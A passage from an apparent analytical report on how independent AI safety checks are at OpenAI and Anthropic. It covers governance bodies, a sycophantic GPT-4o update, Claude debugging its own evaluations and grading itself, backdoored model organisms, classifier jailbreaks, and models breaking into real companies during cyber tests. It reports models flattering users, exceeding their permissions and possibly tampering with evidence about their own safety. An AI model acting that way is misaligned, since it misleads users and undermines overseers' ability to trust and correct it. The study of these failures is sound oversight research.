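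Neither side disputes that the work continues, or that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. They disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same manager still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change. Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

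It also matters who combines the specialists' findings. A model might be fairly good at finding software flaws and at working for days without help, and the combination could be dangerous even if neither skill worries the specialist who measures it. OpenAI gave this job to Preparedness in the first version of its risk policy in 2023. The team ran evaluations, made forecasts, drew on the other safety teams, and combined the results into regular reports. Jain can do the same in the new arrangement, but she also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

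The current policy would not have prevented OpenAI from closing the team. Its appendix on decisions gives duties to an advisory group, the company's leadership, a board committee and "the safety organization leader," but does not mention a Preparedness team.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks the risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that crosses the "High" threshold for any of these risks, and must have them during development if the model crosses the "Critical" threshold.

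The process begins with tests, whose results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the evidence that the safeguards would prevent each one. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Under the policy, the group is to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

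| Body | What it can do | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend | The chief executive or a person he designates, for one-year terms |
| Chief executive or designee | Decide, with or without the group's advice | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review decisions and demand information | The board |
| Full board | Reverse a decision or order a different one | Not an internal appointment |

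Under the policy, the advisory group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its recommendation. The chief executive or his designee picks the group's chair and sets the budget and staffing for carrying out the policy. By IEEE's standards, the group has little managerial independence and no financial independence. It may still have considerable influence, since a chief executive who overrules a written warning takes a personal risk if something goes wrong.

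The board committee is better placed. In 2024, OpenAI announced that it was making the committee independent, with the power to delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. But the committee gets much of its information from the executives it oversees, similar to the way the FAA's Boeing office depended on Boeing.

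The 2023 policy left less to the chief executive's judgment than the 2025 version does. The Preparedness team scored each model's risk from low to critical after safeguards, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below. The 2025 version dropped the lower grades and instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that people who want to launch a model may apply more generously than others.

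OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing an updated policy at all. Under this clause, one careless developer could lead a more careful one to lower its standard. This is the kind of shared influence Salako and Strigini analyzed, but it acts on separate companies instead of separate teams.

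### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing that policy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Automated evaluations had looked good, and so had a trial of the new version with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

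The testers' doubts reached the people making the decision, unlike those of Boeing's reviewers about MCAS. The testers were overruled because they had only an impression to set against favorable numbers, but those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. One training change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like flattery. The trial then measured whether users liked the result. Because training and testing relied on the same imperfect signal, a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in both. The expert testers were the only check that did not rely on that signal.

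OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery at that point, and the Preparedness Framework does not cover it, so formal review by the advisory group offered no protection. The company later promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions. That would give the testers more weight, but the same people would still decide whether to launch.

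### The restrictions on Astra

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level. On August 7 it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Glaese said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

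This is better evidence of a working internal check than the GPT-4o case, because the company's own evaluations led it to stop work it badly wanted to continue. It also gives some support to the July merger, since an executive in charge of both safety and research could hold up training runs without first persuading another department.

But OpenAI had reasons to act besides the internal warning. Its agents had attacked another company a month earlier, and politicians and regulators were asking questions. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so it could have come from the evaluators, the advisory group, Glaese or the chief executive.

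OpenAI's written policy constrained it less than it appeared to. The 2025 version told the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, when Astra might already have been Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the large training run restarted on August 28 and that the company classified Astra as Critical on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers but restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

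The release came less than four weeks after the first pause. That may have been long enough to build the protections, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because the company both wrote the new standard and judged whether it had met it.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). An agent with that fault, asked to fix one program, might also change others.

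Of the three decisions, this one comes closest to a team inside a company stopping a launch. The testers found a fault outside the three tracked risks before any customer had the model, and the release did not go ahead. The GPT-4o testers had made a vaguer complaint about a less dangerous fault and did not stop that release.

Stopping the release was easier because OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks before and was not giving up its whole product line. Another incident with an agent that ignored its limits would also have been very damaging so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. The decision shows that OpenAI's leadership will stop a release when the test results are clear and the public is watching. It is unknown whether a test team could get the same result in a quiet year with a rival releasing a new model.

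Shelving a public release also doesn't settle what the company does with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats use by its own staff as a separate stage before customer access, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Most of the harm at Hugging Face came from agents that no customer had used.

### Equity and the stock listing

OpenAI pays many of its employees partly in shares, so model trainers, safeguard developers, red teams and managers all gain when the company's value rises. It bought back nearly $7 billion of shares in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors expected a stock market listing, possibly in 2027, at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). At $1 trillion, shares worth $1 million in the buyback would be worth about $1.17 million if the company issued no new shares. A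 safety tester who delays a major release puts some of that gain at risk for herself and her colleagues.

A large stake in the company does not always favor a launch, because a serious accident could cut the value of the shares by far more than a delay would, which gives shareholders reason to prevent one. But the benefit of a launch is immediate and nearly certain, while an accident may never happen. The OpenAI Foundation, which can overrule management, also has a stake. It received about 26% of the company when the company restructured in October 2025.

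Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

OpenAI described the changes to its Preparedness team as "streamlining" ahead of the listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relied on the Financial Times. Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, although OpenAI never said that it regarded safety work as a side quest. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability,"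 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test the allegation.

Several senior safety people left in the same period, including Heidecke, ethics lead Chloé Bakalar, and Achiam, who had become chief futurist when Mission Alignment closed. In August, Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026, many of them from the business side, so the departures do not show that safety staff in particular were unhappy. Because of the departures, few of the people in charge of safety checks had been in their jobs for long.

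### The researchers dismissed in 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had let two such organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and they revealed the scale of the attack in their report.

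The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out:

- Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He said that the company told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so.
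- Wang said that the reason she received was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, she wrote, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

Korbak added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he said he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. That ability depends on the agents' written reasoning, which the company hides from its graders during training.

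OpenAI rejected this, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, mentions a breach of trust that the researchers' public letter left out, and says the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. In November it named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors.

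Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company usually keeps personnel matters private, and a company with trade secrets and dangerous models does need rules about information. The researchers have described only what they were told. Their accounts differ, and Wang's is about email, not METR, so one explanation may not cover them all.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had earlier warned him over a memo about poor security that he sent to board members. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

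Other employees can become more careful without knowing the truth of either case. The letter said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Some of Boeing's delegated reviewers had similar worries about reporting pressure. An outside evaluator at OpenAI depends on people like Korbak to explain what the records mean, and learns less if they say as little as possible to protect themselves.

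### Safety staff inside the teams or apart from them

Chen justified the July merger by telling staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and then forget them, far from the engineers who could act on them. Red teams that start work just before release, as some in Ren and colleagues' interviews did, have a similar problem.

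The objection to embedding safety staff in a research team is that they tend to adopt its assumptions and deadlines. In a hypothetical example, a separate safety team that arrives late misses 20% of a model's flaws in every area. Embedded staff know the model better, so they miss only 5% of the flaws in areas the researchers have considered, but they miss 60% in areas nobody on the team has considered.

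| Flaws in places the researchers overlooked | Missed by embedded staff, out of 100 | Missed by a separate team, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 20 |
| 40 of 100 | 27 | 20 |

Embedded staff do better than a separate team when fewer than about 27 of the 100 flaws are in overlooked places. That share is likely to be higher with a new kind of model, and nobody knows it in advance. If the company had both groups, and the separate team's misses were unrelated to those of the embedded staff, only 3 flaws would get through in the first row and about 5 in the second. The stronger argument is therefore for having both groups, but OpenAI's reorganization has moved it toward having one.

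The GPT-4o testers were close enough to the product to notice the problem but had no power to act on it. A company could keep safety analysts in the research teams, where they learn the most, and give the power to block a release to someone research managers cannot appoint or dismiss. OpenAI's board committee comes closest to this, but to block a release in time, it would need to hear from the analysts directly, before the chief executive has decided.

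## Anthropic: separate safety teams that rely on the same models

OpenAI's reorganizations mostly changed who manages the safety staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept separate teams to build safeguards, attack its models and challenge its own safety claims. But Claude now writes most of the company's code and helps run the tests, so these teams increasingly depend on the system they are supposed to check.

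### The teams and who decides

| Unit | Job | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Builds guard models and monitoring, and enforces the rules for users | Also advises the staff who fine-tune Claude on what it should refuse |
| Frontier Red Team | Tests how far a model's abilities go, for example in cyberattacks | Part of the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark, since March 2026 |
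| Alignment Stress-Testing | Looks for holes in the company's safety arguments | Led by Evan Hubinger; sends its objections to the people who approve releases |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Carries out the company's risk policy and approves releases with the chief executive | A post that went in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer |

Hubinger described his team in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, soon after the company revised its risk policy in October 2024. The staff who run the evaluations and build the safeguards are the first line of defense. His team is the second, and it checks their reports for mistakes. It has no results of its own to defend because it does not run the evaluations.

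The team also builds "model organisms," models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, named after the mice and flies of biology labs. One wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Because Anthropic already knows the flaw, it can use such a model to test methods for catching deceptive models. When he founded the team, Hubinger expected to keep some model organisms from the people developing the methods, as a held-out test.

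In 2025 the team reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR for an outside review and included both reviews with the report. The report's writers largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and published without waiting for consensus. Boeing's delegated reviewers had no comparable way to put their doubts on record outside the company.

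The team can object but does not make the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, company experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterward. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

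By IEEE's standards, this is internal checking with limited managerial and financial independence. The officer is also responsible for ensuring that the policy gets enough resources. Anthropic gave that post to its chief science officer, which put a research leader in charge of approving research results, much as OpenAI did with Glaese in 2026.

Some provisions address problems that arose at Boeing and OpenAI. Staff can report violations anonymously and choose a recipient who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

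The policy sets a stricter standard for outsiders. An organization that reviews a Risk Report cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them. Employees who own shares could not meet that standard. Their shares may soon be easier to sell, because Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public.

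Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the arrangement rests on trust because the company can change the contents at any time. The changes have both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April the Trust gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed its promise to share the complete Risk Report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

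### Claude as author and reviewer of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80% figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative, because its records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim. The 80% figure covers the whole company, so Claude's share of the code for safeguards or safety tests may differ.

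An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. Anthropic ran it on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time, so the reviewer was catching mistakes that people had missed.

However, Anthropic describes them as mistakes by its engineers, and Claude has since become the main author of the code. The test therefore measured how well Claude catches human errors. To know how often faulty code will get through, a company needs the reviewer's miss rate on Claude's own errors, which is the comparison behind the coincident-failure ratio.

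Suppose Claude writes 80 of every 100 bugs and people write 20. If the reviewer misses two-thirds of both kinds, about 67 get through. If it misses 80% of Claude's and two-thirds of people's, about 77 get through. The reviewer is still useful, but less useful than the retrospective test suggests.

People also review code at Anthropic, and their mistakes probably differ more from Claude's than the automated reviewer's do. But engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. If the amount of code keeps growing faster than people can read it, the automated reviewer will have to do more of the checking.

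One coding error can affect several models trained with the same software. The error that exposed Claude's written reasoning to its graders affected three models. Anthropic has disclosed nothing to suggest that Claude wrote the faulty code, and human programmers make such errors too. But if the same model writes the training code, writes the code that tests the result and reviews both, it may make the same wrong assumption each time.

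### Guard models trained on Claude's text

In the policy, Anthropic promises guard models at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which its researchers described in January 2025. The researchers began with a list of rules, called a constitution, stating what content is allowed and forbidden. The rules allow questions about mustard, for example, but not about mustard gas. They had Claude write large numbers of sample requests and answers for each rule, then rewrite them in other languages and in the styles of known attacks. They used these examples to train one classifier to screen users' requests and another to screen the model's answers as they appear.

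Even if a guard model trained this way learns its training data well, it can miss harmful content because the people who wrote the rules left out a category of harm, or because Claude wrote poor examples for a category they included. If Claude writes weak Icelandic, its Icelandic examples will be weak too, and a request translated into Icelandic may get past both Claude's refusals and the guard model. But safeguard developers can also use the method to produce examples for cases where they know Claude is weak, which can make the guard model's errors coincide with Claude's less often than if the two were independent.

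In the researchers' automated test, 10,000 machine-written attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected Claude and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place, so the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This miss rate is the right quantity to measure because it concerns the model the classifiers guard. It is low enough to show that classifiers can be useful even when they share an origin with that model. The main uncertainty is the test set. Attackers do not write like the program that generated it, and it may leave out attacks that the classifiers' training examples also lack.

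People also searched for weaknesses in a public challenge in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels, and one of them used a general method that worked on every question. These outside testers found a weakness that the company's automated testing had missed.

In a non-binding plan from October 2024, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described supplementing its classifiers with slower monitors that read conversations afterward. A small model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, would scan everything and pass suspicious material to a stronger one, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic would then use findings from the monitors, red teams and bug bounty hunters to train the classifiers. This would close known gaps quickly, but the monitors would miss any gap that Claude does not recognize as suspicious, so only a person or a different kind of system could report it.

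According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal cybersecurity blog rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. As a result, the company revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A gap may last this long because the people testing a safeguard share the assumptions of those who built it, or because the company misconfigured the system in a place nobody had thought to test.

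Anthropic is also automating attacks on its own safeguards. It ran bug bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and compared the results with those of an automated red-teaming system. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was a system that could find as much as all the bounty hunters combined, and the company declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. If Claude drives that system, the same family of models now writes the examples for the rules, answers users and attacks the defenses.

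Comparing the system with bounty hunters lets Anthropic see which weaknesses only people found and which only the system found. This is more useful than comparing totals. If people keep finding kinds of attack that the system never tries, the bounty is still worth paying for, even if the system finds more overall.

Other developers also derive guard models from their own base models. Meta built the first Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama 2, Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of its open model gpt-oss, in 2025. These guard models are free to download, so a company that runs Llama could protect it with Google's guard model instead of Meta's, which would at least avoid relying on the same base model for both. OpenAI's model takes the user's written rules as input each time it runs, so companies with different rules can use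 the same model, but they would all share any weakness in how it applies them.

### Claude in the tests of Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on a model's tests, with each major release. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that ran its own evaluations and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use such access to influence how its abilities were measured, although it did not think Opus 4.6 had done so.

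Unlike this risk, a shared blind spot is an accident, and a person who checks a random sample of the test code would have a fair chance of noticing it. A model trying to pass would choose changes that reviewers were unlikely to notice, so the same sample would be weaker evidence. The policy also warns that heavily used AI systems could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers consider whether AI has tampered with much of the key evidence.

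Anthropic's estimate of that risk has been rising. In its spring 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to rud.is.

Anthropic also uses Claude to evaluate Claude. In *When AI builds itself*, a Claude judge decides whether each coding session succeeded. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models proposed a next step, and a separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's. Proposals from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those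 from the best model of April 2026 were judged better 64% of the time.

Anthropic checked this judge for bias on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good. The judge rated the models' choice better in only about 20% of them, so it does not simply prefer anything a model writes. But it could still make the same mistakes as the models. If it also took a false lead for a promising one, it would mark following that lead as a good step, unless the end of the session showed that the lead was false. The easiest way to check would be to have researchers from outside the session judge a sample without seeing Claude's verdicts.

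The company has also given Claude some safety research. In April 2026 it reported that a group of Claude agents had studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0%, the performance of the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

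People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' success also depended on a score that someone else had defined, which most safety questions lack. If Claude proposed both the method for making Claude safe and the test of that method, nobody would have an outside reference for checking either.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

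All this matters less if two models, or one model in two roles, make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

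similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they would pick the same wrong option on about a third of those 4. Their expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If instead both are right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, always with the same wrong answer, they agree on 80%, and their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical answers. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect when both models gave substantial probability to the same wrong answer.

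The researchers then asked models to judge other models' answers. One judge, a Google Gemma model, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models from six organizations. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the effect grew with similarity. This is the same arrangement as Claude grading Claude, except that the judges and the models they graded varied in how similar they were.

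Researchers also found that training a strong model on a weak model's labels worked better when the two models knew different things, so a supervisor from the same model family may teach less.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different method and more than 350 models, and supports Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for models guessing at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often, but large and accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

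Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The answer key for the question set, MMLU, also contains errors. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. This happens more as models improve and real mistakes become rarer. The trend toward similar errors is therefore less certain than the finding that errors overlap.

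Neither study tested guard models, and the studies' measures do not carry over to them directly. A guard model either allows a message or does not, so two guard models that are both wrong about a message always agree. The relevant measure for guard models is how often both are wrong, divided by how often both would be wrong by chance. In the 100-question example, both models are wrong on 10 questions, compared with 4 expected by chance, a ratio of 2.5.

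### What a shared substrate changes

Ghanem uses the term "shared generative substrate" for everything upstream that two AI roles have in common and that shapes their mistakes. Two organizations that use the same AI model share such a substrate, so the separation specified in standards such as IEEE's is no longer a reason to expect them to make different mistakes.

He explains that such a model tends to write what seems likely to be right. If it treats a certain kind of flaw as correct when it writes code, it will probably do the same when it reviews the code or chooses what to attack. That raises the covariance in the escape formula. An attacker who slips bad examples into the training data could also corrupt all the roles at once.

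He divides the substrate into six dimensions so that a company can ask about each one separately.

| Dimension | What two roles may share | How to test for it | Does buying a model from another vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public code, documents and lists of known flaws | Compare the sources; plant harmless markers in public data | Usually not |
| Model lineage | The same base model, or a common "teacher" model | Coincident-failure ratio; agreement on mistakes | Partly |
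| Training procedure and vendor | Safety training, feedback data and evaluation sets | Compare vendors; hide who wrote each answer | Yes |
| Tools and context | Agent software, standing instructions and search sources | Audit the configuration; plant test attacks | No |
| Method of checking | Both sides rely on learned judgment | Measure each type of flaw separately | No |
| Basis of the check | A model's expectation, a specification or the real need | Have the owner of the requirement review it | No |

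At Anthropic, Claude's training and the classifiers overlap in the first three rows because Claude wrote the classifiers' examples. The code reviewer and the coding agent probably overlap in the fourth as well. The Stress-Testing team's work relates to the last row because its members question the safety argument as well as the evidence for it. More tests by Claude could not replace this human contribution.

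Ghanem cites studies that test separate parts of his argument. An analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models found security flaws in at least 62%, and the models made broadly the same errors. Other researchers found that models acting as judges recognize their own writing and prefer it. These results and the coding-agent repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment are consistent with his argument, but they concern pairs of programs or models, and his claim about all three roles is still a hypothesis.

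He also describes a test that could prove him wrong. A researcher would calculate the coincident-failure ratio for pairs from the same model, pairs from different vendors, and pairs with a checker that is not an AI model. If the ratio stays near 1 even when the same model fills both roles, the hypothesis fails. Anthropic is well placed to run the test because it has model organisms, years of bug bounty reports and a large record of bugs by both people and Claude.

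Until someone runs it, his framework for deciding how much an AI system may do unsupervised gives no credit to a checker that shares the builder's underlying model. This seems too harsh as a description of such checkers, since classifiers trained on Claude's text blocked most attacks on Claude. It is easier to defend as a rule for deciding when to remove human supervision, because a company that has not measured the ratio does not know how much credit to give.

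### Checks that do not come from the same model

Builders and checkers could use models from different vendors. This removes some of the overlap, but much of it remained in the 2026 experiments with AI-written programs. Vendors train on much of the same public text, and Ghanem expects overlap in data and lineage to predict the ratio better than the vendor's name does.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own models or better, but saw more worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI ran mostly its own internal tests and cautioned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree. Models from both companies probably shared this fault because they were trained on people's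 approval, so a second vendor's model might have been bad at detecting it.

Other checks do not involve learned judgment. A sanitizer stops a program when it reads memory it should not touch, whoever wrote the program. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records the crashes, which are evidence that does not depend on a model's judgment. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, automated systems that combined language models with such tools found 54 of 63 planted flaws without human help. They produced accepted repairs for 68% of the flaws they found, and also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

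Formal proof goes further. Researchers proved mathematically that seL4, a small operating-system core, does what its specification requires. The proof shares no assumptions with a language model, but it holds only if the specification is right and the compiler and hardware behave as assumed.

Anthropic could use checks like these on the software around Claude more easily than on Claude's answers. An ordinary test can confirm that the grader receives no written reasoning each time the training code runs, and it would have caught the error that affected three models. A sanitizer can't determine whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, because nobody has a complete specification of a dangerous answer. Realistically, another model or a person has to judge that.

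People are not automatically independent either. In an experiment Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident in it. Ghanem still thinks IEEE's three kinds of independence matter for human reviewers, because the standard was written with people in mind. Hubinger's team would keep more independence if it read a safety report and the test results behind it before reading Claude's analysis of either.

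## One testing contractor for several AI developers

A developer that does not want one model to build, guard and attack a system can hire an outside firm with its own staff, tools and methods. But if its competitors hire the same firm, one mistake there can affect them all. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that one of its models had entered the computer systems of real organizations during a security test. All four were clients of Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular has 50 employees, its founders told Globes (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*).

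Irregular builds networks for made-up companies and has a model try to break in and find hidden information. Developers switch off their usual guard models for such tests to learn what the model itself can do. Safety then depends on the network boundary that keeps the test machines off the internet. If that boundary is open, a model told that everything it can reach is part of the exercise may attack a real company.

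### Whose tests they were

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that all three incidents happened while Claude was running inside Irregular's test environment or interacting with it. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) adds that all four took place in tests with the same partner.

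Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, told Globes that not all the cases found at Anthropic involved his company. He may have meant an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August, which also involved Claude but not Irregular.

The other three developers also named Irregular. OpenAI (2026) did so on August 4. The next day, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed on September 18 a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

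### Who noticed, and who told the others

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's systems during an Irregular test | Mynavi News |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's first three reported incidents | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems during an Irregular test | Hindustan Times |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face, in a test that did not involve Irregular | Anthropic |
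| July 23 | Anthropic starts searching its own test records and stops all its cyberattack tests | Anthropic |
| July 24 | Anthropic has found three incidents | Anthropic |
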